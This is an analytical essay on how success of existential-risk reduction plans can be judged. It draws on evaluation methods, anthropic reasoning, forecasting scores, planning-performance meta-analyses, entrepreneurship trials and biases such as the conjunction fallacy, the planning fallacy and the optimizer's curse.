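# How well do strategic plans for reducing existential risk succeed?

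## What would it mean for a plan against existential risk to succeed?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who study it focus mostly on human-made dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Over the past two decades, a small field of research institutes, charities and think tanks has formed to work on these dangers. According to *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), philanthropists have given the field hundreds of millions of dollars. Its organisations write strategic plans, which explain how a particular piece of work, such as a research programme or a campaign for a law, will make catastrophe less likely. It is hard to say how often such plans succeed, because scholars disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe and, more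 seriously, because the plans aim to lower a probability, which nobody can observe directly.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition causes most of the difficulty, but extinction also needs careful definition. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the concern can only be premature extinction, and that the arrival of a successor species need not be a loss. A definition limited to extinction also leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild or a world dictatorship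 that never falls.

Defining existential catastrophe by the value that humanity loses includes those cases, but it can make it impossible to tell at the time whether a catastrophe has happened. Just after a dictator seized the whole world, for example, an observer could not know whether the regime would last forever or for thirty years, and so whether this was an existential catastrophe. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability), which an observer could at least try to apply at the time.

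Cremer and Kemp object to defining existential risk by lost value, because any such definition ties the field to the values of whoever does the valuing. Bostrom's later typology treats a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, so a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would fall into the same category as one that nuclear war killed off this century. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes narrowing the term to mean primarily extinction, partly because writers on AI use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they were synonyms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human control, which seems the safest practice when judging whether a given plan worked.

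The choice can reverse a verdict. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a future in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable at every later time. The paper splits the gain from any action into two parts:

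(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Here P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with the action (1) and without it (0). If K₀ is 1 and bioterrorism is the only danger, the fall in risk adds 0.01 to the overall expected value and the damage to the future subtracts 0.05, so the world government leaves things worse by 0.04. It still succeeds completely as a plan against extinction. If the government had been much harsher, it would have replaced one existential risk with another under Bostrom's definition. Whether a plan lowered a risk is a separate question from whether it was worth carrying out, and there is little evidence even on the first.

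### From a grant to a lower risk

A theory of change is a step-by-step account of how an organisation's activities are meant to lead to its final goal. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, describes a chain in which inputs (money and work) produce outputs, outputs produce outcomes, and outcomes produce a long-term impact. A good theory of change also records the assumptions behind each link and how strong the evidence for them is. The guidance recommends listing reasons why each step might fail, too.

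Suppose a foundation grants $2 million to a university group that works on biological security. The group publishes a paper showing how companies that make DNA to order could spot a customer who is assembling a dangerous virus from harmless-looking fragments. A trade association turns the method into a screening practice, and most of the companies adopt it. A would-be attacker can no longer buy the parts, and the chance of an engineered pandemic that ends civilisation falls.

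Each step in that story depends on an assumption. The grant has to fund work that nobody would otherwise have done. The method has to work on real orders, where false alarms cost money, as well as on the paper's test cases. Companies have to believe that their customers will not leave for cheaper rivals that skip the screening. And the attacker has to be someone who would have ordered the DNA by post and has no other way of getting it. The research group controls very little of this. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) places the limit of the team's control at the output, which an evaluator can credit to the team. In this example the output is the paper, and the later steps depend on other people's decisions.

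"The plan succeeded" can mean that the group spent the grant as agreed and published a sound paper. It can mean that an intermediate outcome came about, a change between the output and the final goal, such as the companies adopting the practice. Or it can mean that the risk fell, which is the only one of the three that the foundation was paying for. Annual reports can document publication easily and adoption with some effort.

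To separate these claims, we have to ask what would have happened without the project. Suppose 40 of 50 companies adopt the screening. If a law already on its way would have obliged 38 of them to do something equivalent, the plan accounts for only two. Even if all 40 adopted it because of the paper, the risk may have hardly changed, because an attacker needs only one seller and ten still don't screen.

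The risk may even have risen. A paper on how to catch disguised orders also shows readers which disguises currently work, and if a plan raises the risk it was meant to lower, it has backfired. Cremer and Kemp call the general danger "response risk", and they think the field runs a good deal of it. A plan can also look like a failure when it has worked. If the yearly risk climbs from 0.2% to 0.3% as the technology spreads, but would have climbed to 0.4% without the screening, the plan succeeded even though the world became more dangerous.

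Evaluators usually estimate a counterfactual by comparison with people or places that the project did not reach. According to the UK government's guidance, this requires a comparable group, enough data, and an effect large enough to distinguish from noise. It works best for a self-contained project in a stable setting with short-term results. A plan against existential risk affects the whole world, which leaves no comparison group, and its effect might be a fraction of a percentage point. For cases without a comparison group, the guidance describes theory-based methods. One of them, contribution analysis, checks whether events followed each link in the project's theory of change and whether something else explains them better. Applied to the DNA plan, it could establish that the companies read the paper and changed their procedures because of it, but not how many pandemics this prevented.

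### Why survival is weak evidence

Everybody can observe that humanity is still here, and strictly speaking this counts in a plan's favour. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) states the general rule that evidence shifts belief towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. How much survival counts therefore depends on the probability of survival if the plan worked, divided by the probability of survival if the plan did nothing.

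If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.2% and a successful plan halves it, the plan raises the chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe from about 96% (0.998^20) to about 98% (0.999^20).

| Effect of the plan | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 20 years | Weight of survival against "did nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved the risk | 0.1% | 98.0% | 1.02 |
| Did nothing | 0.2% | 96.1% | 1 |
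| Doubled the risk | 0.4% | 92.3% | 0.96 |

Two decades of survival are 1.02 times as likely if the plan worked as if it did nothing. Someone who began with even odds should therefore put 50.5% on the plan having worked. It would take about 2,300 years of survival for the factor to reach ten. The bottom row is perhaps more worrying, since everybody would very probably have survived even if the plan had doubled the danger.

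Survival can be more informative over longer periods. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the natural rate were as high as one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. The argument works because μt is large, about 14 in this case. For a yearly risk of 0.2% over 20 years, μt is only 0.04, which gives a 96% chance of survival, so surviving is weak evidence that the risk was lower. The long record also can't limit the risks that the plans address, because our ancestors did not face them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues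 say that no similar guarantee holds for nuclear or biological warfare.

Some philosophers and physicists doubt that survival counts even this much. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom 2005) argues that the Earth's long history does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can only find themselves in places that escaped. Thomas replies that people should judge by the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had any other. We learn nothing about a Mediterranean diet from the lack of fatal heart attacks among ten centenarians who eat it, but we would learn a lot if we picked ten young people at random and all of them reached 100 on it. On Thomas's analysis, humanity's survival does support a low rate of catastrophe, much as a long run of tails supports the view that a coin seldom lands heads. That seems right, but the dispute makes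 little difference when judging a twenty-year plan, because if Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning applied in full, the factor would only drop from 1.02 to 1.

### How to score a probability

If the result shows so little about whether a plan worked, an assessor has to rely on probabilities, and there must be some way to judge whether those are right. An estimate can start from a base rate, which is the share of past cases of a given kind that succeeded. For example, if 12 of 60 earlier voluntary safety standards spread to most of their industry, the base rate is 20%. Those 60 standards are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate. Someone who counts only the 20 standards backed by large customers as comparable, and finds that 10 of them spread, will start from 50% instead. There is no base rate for human extinction, since it has never happened.

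Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about seven times in ten. Calibration alone is not much of an achievement. A forecaster who gives each of 100 bills a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated if 30 pass, but the forecasts do not distinguish likely bills from unlikely ones. Resolution is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster with good resolution would have put most of the 30 bills that passed near 90% and most of the others near 5%.

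The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if not. A perfect record scores 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is nearly useless for judging forecasts of the catastrophe itself. If one forecaster puts this year's risk at 0.2%, another puts it at 2%, and the year passes safely, they score 0.000004 and 0.0004, a tiny difference for estimates that are a factor of ten apart. The score works far better for events that are neither very rare nor very distant, such as whether 40 companies will have adopted a practice by a given date.

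### The evidence that remains

Most of the usable evidence is therefore indirect and concerns the intermediate steps between a plan and a reduction in risk. Research on planning in businesses, charities and public bodies can show whether organisations with more detailed plans do better, at least where performance is measurable. Records from comparable efforts, such as campaigns for new laws or programmes of applied research, provide base rates for intermediate outcomes. Investigators can use histories of older plans, including evaluations of strategies against nuclear weapons, to trace who persuaded whom, and can check the organisers' accounts against archives and witnesses. Funders and strategists have also left dated predictions that anyone can now score. All this evidence needs more careful handling than it would in a field like global health, because existential risk reduction has no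 independent evaluator and much of the record comes from the organisations themselves.

The last link, from an adopted practice to a lower risk, is the hardest to establish by any of these methods. Evaluators have to rely mostly on models and arguments, though an indirect test is sometimes possible. In the DNA example, investigators could try to order fragments of a harmless imitation virus from all 50 companies, before and after screening begins, and count how many parcels arrive.

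## Do organisations with detailed plans get better results?

Management researchers have argued for more than half a century about whether organisations that plan do better than those that don't. Most of them studied businesses and public bodies, where there is at least some performance to measure. *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research* (Amoo, Lodorfos and Mahtab, 2022) lists studies that found a benefit from planning, others that found a weak and doubtful one, and several that found no link.

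### The average correlation

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate. The one that best fits this question was published in 2019 and covers both public and private organisations. Amoo and colleagues cite it among the evidence in favour of planning. It combines 87 correlations between strategic planning and performance from 31 studies in peer-reviewed journals. A correlation of 0 means the two have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means they have a perfect one, with both rising together. The average was 0.229, with a 95% interval from 0.186 to 0.271.

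The correlation between planning and performance lies between small (0.1) and moderate (0.3) by the usual conventions. Squaring it shows that about 5% of the differences in performance go along with differences in planning. If both follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 organisations in the top half for planning would also be in the top half for performance, compared with 50 by chance. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average covers a wide range.

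Most of these studies looked at formal planning, in which an organisation analyses itself and its surroundings, sets goals and writes plans to reach them. A few looked instead at how many options the planners considered, which mattered about as much, or how many people took part, which mattered less. None of these is quite the same as how detailed a plan is. The link between planning and performance was strongest when researchers measured effectiveness, meaning whether the organisation met its goals, and nearly disappeared when they measured efficiency. Planning may help organisations meet their goals, but the pattern could also arise because organisations that write their goals down tend to choose ones they can reach.

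A more serious problem is that most of the studies used the same survey to measure both planning and performance. A manager who thinks the organisation is well run will probably rate it highly on both, which creates a correlation even if planning has no effect. Correlations in the nine studies that used more than one source were 0.164 lower on average, other things being equal. If the correlations are split between the two groups in roughly the same proportion as the studies, the average is about 0.27 with a single source and 0.11 with several. At 0.11, the figure of 57 organisations in every 100 falls to 53 or 54.

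The published studies may also be skewed towards favourable results. The authors ran two tests for publication bias, both of which check whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, as would happen if small studies with weak results stayed unpublished. The Egger test found strong signs of bias. The Begg test fell just short of the usual threshold (1.88 against 1.96), but it leaned the same way and is generally less sensitive. The authors concluded that they could not rule out publication bias. *Thirty-five years of strategic planning and firm performance research* (2006), a meta-analysis of 39 studies and 5,223 firms, gives an idea of how much such bias could matter. Planning was associated with a performance advantage of 0.257 standard deviations, but adjusting for missing studies cut this to 0.109, with an interval that included zero.

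Crude measures of planning have the opposite effect, making the correlation look weaker than it is. *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (1991), which pooled 29 samples, found modest correlations and argued for this reason that the true ones were higher. Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2023), in *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship*, corrected for measurement error and for the practice of sorting firms into just two groups. Across 183 samples, 84 of them new to this kind of review, they still found a positive correlation between planning and performance, which had been stable over time. The correlation is therefore probably real, but probably small when the performance data don't come from the planners themselves.

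### The case against formal planning

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg, the best-known critic of formal planning, argued that analysis does not produce strategic ideas and that a finished plan commits managers to one course of action. A related school, logical incrementalism, holds that good strategies emerge from small steps that people adjust as they learn. If the critics are right, planning should do worst where conditions are least predictable.

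Hamann and colleagues found a stronger link between planning and performance for organisations in uncertain environments than for those in stable ones, though the results depended on how researchers had measured planning and performance. This finding and the positive average are both evidence against the critics' view, but they don't refute it. A firm classed as having formal planning may replace its plan every quarter, which is much of what Mintzberg recommended.

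A different objection, from Amoo and colleagues, is that most researchers measured whether an organisation had drawn up a plan but not whether anybody carried it out. If execution decides the result, a study that leaves it out could find almost any relationship between planning and performance.

The 2019 meta-analysis also found no studies of planning across several organisations, such as partnerships between government and charities. Such studies would be especially relevant to existential risk, because a company's plan mostly directs its own staff, whereas the DNA-screening plan depends mostly on outsiders.

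### One survey, three answers

A strong correlation between planning and results could arise because plans improve results or because successful organisations write more plans. In *Small Business Planning is Sticky*, Mole and Goswami (2025) show how much the answer depends on the comparison used. They used a government survey that follows UK firms with fewer than 250 employees. They counted a firm as planning if it had a business plan that it updated at least once a year, and measured productivity as turnover per employee.

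A simple comparison of firms with and without a plan, made for each year from 2015 to 2023, showed a statistically significant gap at the 5% level in only two of the nine years. Firms without a plan were about 5% ahead in 2018, but firms with one were about 7% ahead in 2021.

The researchers then matched each of the 2,631 planning firms in the 2023 data with a firm that had no plan but was similar in size, age, exports, use of technology and other characteristics. After matching, the planners were about 9.5% more productive. Matching can only account for characteristics the survey covered, and these did not include how good the managers were.

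A third method compares each firm's results in years when it had a plan with its results in years when it didn't, which removes the effect of any quality of the firm that stays constant. The advantage then disappeared, with estimates within 2% of zero for firms with between one and 249 employees. For businesses with no employees, having a plan was associated with considerably lower productivity, but the margin of error is wide. This method is limited because it uses only firms that switch, and on average 82% of planners still had a plan the following year and 89% of non-planners still had none.

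The simplest explanation for the three results is that much of the 9.5% reflects differences between firms that plan and firms that don't, rather than the effect of planning. Timing may also contribute. Mole and Goswami cite Gibson and Cassar's finding that small firms often start planning after a period of growth.

There is less evidence about detail itself. Mole and Goswami cite a 1998 study by Rue and Ibrahim in which plans with quantified objectives and performance monitoring were associated with better outcomes, though few small firms had such plans. The same doubt about managers applies here. *Planning and performance in teams*, a meta-analysis of research on work groups, found that planning was more closely related to performance when researchers had assessed its quality than when they had assessed its quantity, which hints that a longer plan is not necessarily a better one. The paper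 also cautions that most of the studies were too small and that self-reports may have biased them.

### Do business plans help new companies?

Someone planning against existential risk is more like a founder than the manager of an established factory, because they are planning something that has no track record. In *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?*, Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa (2010) pooled the research on small firms and concluded that planning helps overall, but that the benefit depends significantly on how new the firm is and on the culture it operates in.

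Delmar and Shane found in 2003 that founders who planned were less likely to disband their ventures, according to a review by Mole and Goswami. Greene and Hopp later tried to separate the effect of planning from differences between founders who plan and those who don't. They found that planning was associated with viability, but also that founders' education, growth ambitions and need for finance influenced whether they planned. Karlsson and Honig reported in 2009 that some founders wrote a plan and then hardly looked at it again, so any benefit from those plans must have come from the thinking that went into them.

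Venture capitalists seem to give planning documents little weight. *Form or substance* (Kirsch, Goldfarb and Gera, 2009) examined 722 funding requests to one American venture capital firm, of which 58 succeeded, and found only weak associations between the form and content of the planning documents and the firm's decisions. In announcing the study, the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2009) advised founders to put their time into any other activity that builds the business. That advice goes further than the evidence, which comes from the dot-com boom and concerns only whether plans persuade investors, not whether the funded companies did well. *Uncovering Knowledge Structures of Venture Capital Investment Decision Making*, a study of 143 funded and rejected plans, suggests that investors were looking at the team instead, since a good team was critical if a proposal was to escape rejection.

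### Teaching founders to test a plan

Randomised trials assign training by chance, so differences in results can't be put down to more capable founders writing better plans. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four such trials in Italy and Britain, with 759 firms in total.

All the founders took a free course from experienced mentors. Both groups in each trial attended the same number of sessions and learned the same tools, including the business model canvas (a chart of nine parts of a business, such as its customers, costs and sources of revenue), interviews, surveys and experiments. The control group could use these tools however it liked. The instructors taught the other group to state a theory of why the business would create value, derive hypotheses from it, test them and revise the plan accordingly. The trials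 therefore measured the effect of teaching founders to state and test their plans' assumptions, not the effect of planning itself, since both groups learned to plan.

One founder in the London trial sold consumer electronics. His theory was that customers know little about technology and only want their particular problem solved, so a shop should advertise solutions and leave out the technical information. To test it, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and the rest as ordinary products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

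Research assistants telephoned the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. The table gives the difference the extra training made in each trial. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of a difference at least that large if the training had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Founders who gave up their project | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points (0.65) | +€10,799 (0.13) |
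| Milan 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points (0.04) | +€1,517 (0.14) |
| Turin 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points (0.08) | +€3,254 (0.03) |
| London 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points (0.04) | +€12,228 (0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points (0.001) | +€6,999 (0.03) |

The clearest effect of training founders to test their plans was that more of them gave up. About a third of all the firms gave up during the study, and the training raised the share by nearly ten percentage points. Trained founders who gave up also did so earlier. Camuffo and colleagues count this as a success, because a founder who drops a hopeless idea can put the time and money into something else. Delmar and Shane had treated founders' persistence as a benefit of planning. Both can be right about their own samples, but an organisation's persistence doesn't show whether its plan was good.

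The trials can't show directly that the abandoned ideas would have failed. The revenue figures offer some support, since the trained group earned more on average even though more of its members had stopped. But that result is fragile, because it is statistically significant in only one of the four trials, and most firms earned little or nothing while one reported nearly €1.5 million. A single firm of that size raises the average of a group of 380 by about €3,900, which is more than half the gap between the groups.

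The effect on changes of strategy is even less certain. In the first trial, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, the trained founders made more major changes to their product or their intended customers. An earlier version of the combined analysis, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported that they made fewer. The published version found no clear effect on the total number of changes, but trained founders were more likely to change course exactly once and less likely to do so more than twice. Founders with a tested theory plausibly make fewer random changes, but another trial is needed because the finding has changed so much between analyses.

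Still, these trials are the best evidence in the literature, and they concern testing. No comparable trial has isolated the effect of writing a plan, or a longer one. *Should entrepreneurs plan or just storm the castle?* had already recommended combining planning with learning as one goes, and the trials give that advice some experimental support.

### Do theories of change improve results?

Charities and research programmes usually plan with a theory of change. No study seems to have tested whether a better theory of change leads to better results. Such a study would need to score a set of them for quality or detail at the start and compare the scores with what the projects later achieved.

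The closest evidence is a long case history of a programme on climate change and food security, which CGIAR, an international network for agricultural research, ran from 2008 to 2021. *Theories of Change for Transformation*, by Thornton, Cramer and colleagues, describes how the programme adopted theories of change. It first used logical frameworks, which are tables of goals, activities and expected results. In 2013 and 2014 it tried theories of change in six new projects, and after a year it extended them to the entire portfolio. Staff regularly reviewed their assumptions, and managers scored each project every year, giving heavy weight to outcomes.

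Thornton and colleagues were enthusiastic about the approach, yet they report that most of the major benefits were internal learning within the project teams. They add that a robust evaluation of its effectiveness is still some way off, and that there is little evidence on whether heavier use of a theory of change justifies the resources it takes. The pilot could not have settled this, because the programme had picked the six projects by competition, so they may well have been better than the rest from the start, and the quick extension to all projects left no comparison group.

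Their one claim about detail is that a theory of change is more likely to succeed if it names a particular supplier, or even a person who works there, than if it lists "the private sector" as a partner. Their example is crop insurance in South Asia, where uptake grew after the team worked directly with one large insurer. The suggestion is sensible and fits the trials, because a team can find out whether a named company will cooperate. But one success, picked out afterwards, can't establish that naming partners improves results. The funders they interviewed complained that some theories of change become too complicated, extend beyond what researchers control, and lack rigour about how outcomes lead to impact.

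Devon Kearney, who has worked with human rights charities for over 20 years, argues in Alliance magazine that every theory of change is wrong, because a few people in a conference room cannot foresee how a society will respond. Kearney still thinks every organisation needs one to guide decisions and explain its work, and advises funders to map the plausible theories in a field and support as many as possible. That may suit human rights campaigns, which mostly push in the same direction. It is riskier where plans can backfire, because funders who support every plausible plan would also support the harmful ones.

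### What carries over to existential risk

The founders in the trials found out within weeks whether customers wanted what they were selling. A team working on existential risk can't find out that way whether it will achieve its final goal, but it can test the earlier steps. The biosecurity group could try its screening method on a month of real orders before approaching the trade association, and could decide beforehand what rate of false alarms would make it stop.

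This part of the business evidence transfers most easily to safety plans, but the comparison is limited because a market eventually tests a whole business plan at once. A safety plan can pass every early test and still fail at the last step without anybody finding out. Detail in the early steps doesn't fix that, and it may make people more confident than they should be.

The correlations transfer less well, because capable teams write better plans. Experience and education are plausible confounders. *Of those who plan* (Brinckmann, Dew and colleagues, 2018) pooled research on how they affect people's readiness to plan, and Mole and Goswami report that it found both influence whether and how people plan. Suppose that half of all teams are capable and succeed 40% of the time, while the others succeed 20% of the time. Suppose too that 80% of the capable teams write detailed plans, against 40%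 of the rest, and that the plans themselves make no difference. Teams with detailed plans will then succeed 33% of the time and teams without them 25%. The correlation is 0.09, close to the rough figure of 0.11 for studies with more than one source of data.

A funder could still use a detailed plan as a sign of a capable team, even if writing it had no effect on the work, but this sign is easy to fake. Social enterprises often plan more to look legitimate than to meet operational needs, according to research that Mole and Goswami cite. If applicants learn that detail wins grants, weak teams will write detailed plans too, and funders will learn less from them about who can do the work.

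## Are people too confident in detailed plans, and why?

A detailed plan can mislead the people who write it as well as the funders who read it, because a long series of likely steps is much less likely to succeed than any one of them. If a plan has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has a 35% chance. The rule is to multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on:

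P(all steps) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × …

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Five steps all work | Ten steps all work |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |

Small overestimates of each step's chance of success compound into a large overestimate for the whole plan. Someone who rates every step of a ten-step plan at 95% when the true chance is 90% will give the plan about a 60% chance of success instead of 35%.

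Each detail added to a plan lowers the chance that events will follow the plan exactly, but it lowers the chance of reaching the goal only if the goal depends on that detail. Writing a step down doesn't make a plan less likely to work. The DNA-screening plan needed a workable method and willing companies whether or not anybody listed them. If the plan also says that the trade association will adopt the method at its spring meeting, a delay until autumn proves the plan wrong but does little harm to the goal.

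### Why added detail is convincing

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is on its own. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people readily break this rule. In their best-known problem, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. They were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

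A test closer to strategic planning involved 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%. The second estimate was more than three times the first, but it should have been lower because it required an invasion as well as a suspension.

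Some critics blame the Linda result on the wording, since people might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist when the other option mentions feminism. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by describing her as a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, but 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the objection can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each group saw only one statement.

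A more charitable explanation is that forecasters in the second group who had not thought of an invasion of Poland learned of a new way relations could collapse, and could reasonably raise their estimates. The first group's mistake would then be a lack of imagination. This may well be part of the explanation, but a funder comparing a detailed plan with a vague one will still think the detailed plan is likelier to work simply because it supplies a story.

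Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the rates don't show how often people make such mistakes in ordinary life. Doctors who ranked a patient's likely symptoms broke the rule 91% of the time, despite their medical knowledge. Statistical training helped when the comparison was obvious. On one version of the Linda problem, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

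The wording of the question also made a large difference. When the researchers asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25% did. The error rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Some psychologists think counts reduce the error mainly because they are less ambiguous than probabilities. Whatever the reason, an assessor could use the same method by asking in how many of 100 similar cases the companies would adopt the screening, and in how many of those it would stop an attacker.

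Tversky and Kahneman also explain why plans in particular seem safer than they are. People can easily picture success, which is a single sequence of likely steps. Failure can happen in many ways, each unlikely, and nobody pictures them all.

### Predicting when a task will be finished

People commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested this by asking people when they would finish a task and comparing their answers with when they did. In the first study, 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis gave best estimates that averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5. Only 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

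The researchers had also asked when the students would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Only 49% finished by that date. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real gap was wider. Students who predicted they would take longer usually did, so the estimates were a fairly good guide to the order in which students would finish, but not to the dates.

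In a second experiment, students were on average 74% sure that they would finish a piece of academic work by their predicted date, but only 37% did. The researchers told some of the students in advance that the study would check their accuracy, but this made no difference, so the students were probably not just trying to make a good impression.

A third experiment suggests that the optimism came from focusing on plans. Students spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of the thoughts concerned their plans for the work, 3% concerned obstacles that might arise, and 7% concerned past experience, mostly successes.

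In the fourth experiment, Buehler and colleagues tried to correct the bias. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Some students just predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group recalled this and then wrote a plausible story in which the new assignment went the same way.

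| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and linked it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past did not remove the students' bias, but linking it to the task did. Their individual predictions were still no more accurate, because they now erred in both directions. A funder who applied this correction to a set of grants might predict the average delay correctly and still not know which projects would be late.

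In the last experiment, people who predicted when somebody else would finish relied more on that person's past, and they overestimated the time needed. So an outside assessor's more pessimistic forecast isn't necessarily more accurate than the team's own.

The basic finding has held up in later research. *Backward planning* cites studies that found people underestimated completion times across a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. But one of those studies, by Kruger and Evans in 2004, found that listing a task's components reduced the bias. Detail may therefore help when it reminds people of work they had forgotten. All these experiments measured delay rather than failure. Delay matters more for a safety plan than for a thesis, because the dangerous technology may arrive before the plan is carried out.

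### Two kinds of explanation

Writing a plan may raise the writer's confidence in it. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that something was true, or would happen, after they had to explain or imagine it. Koehler proposes that people doing such a task temporarily assume the possibility is true and assess how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they look for, at the expense of the alternatives. If that is right, a team that spends months working out how its plan could succeed will end up too sure of it, even if it learns nothing new. Putting comparable effort into explaining how the plan could fail might reduce this overconfidence through the same mechanism.

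Explaining something can also reduce confidence. Rozenblit and Keil found in 2002 that people overrate their understanding of how things work, an error they called the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and they read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

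Researchers have since also found the illusion in experts and children. Its cause is less clear. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. A difficult explanation may therefore make people more modest in general, rather than showing them a particular gap in their knowledge of zips.

Koehler's review and the zip experiments seem to conflict, but they involved different tasks. People explaining why an outcome would happen can tell a good story and skip the difficult parts, which is harder to do when they have to explain how each part moves the next. A theory of change can be either kind of explanation. "The paper will persuade companies to screen their orders" is a story, and it becomes closer to a mechanism if the writer adds who in the company will read the paper, what they would have to spend and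 why they would accept the cost. Trying to add these details should make writers less confident if they don't have the answers, but that prediction needs a direct test on people who write plans.

### Why the winning plan usually disappoints

Overconfidence can arise even when the original estimates are unbiased. Suppose a foundation scores 20 equally good plans, and each score contains a random error that is as likely to raise it as to lower it. The foundation picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the most positive error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winning score is on average about 1.9 standard deviations too high, or about 19 points if the standard deviation is 10 points.

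James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The average overestimate grows with the number of options. In their figures, which Ben-Haim reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), it is 0.85 standard deviations with three equal options and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about two standard deviations for 30.

The curse applies even when the plans are not equally good, as Ben-Haim shows in a short proof. The winning plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher than that plan's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best plan's score. That error averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

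The effect shrinks as the plans differ more in true value, because the best plan is then more likely to score highest. Smith and Winkler first overstated how fast it shrinks because of a fault in their simulation, which they fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). If three plans have true values one standard deviation apart, the winning score is on average 0.54 standard deviations too high, not 0.22 as first printed. In that case, the foundation would choose the best plan 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.21.

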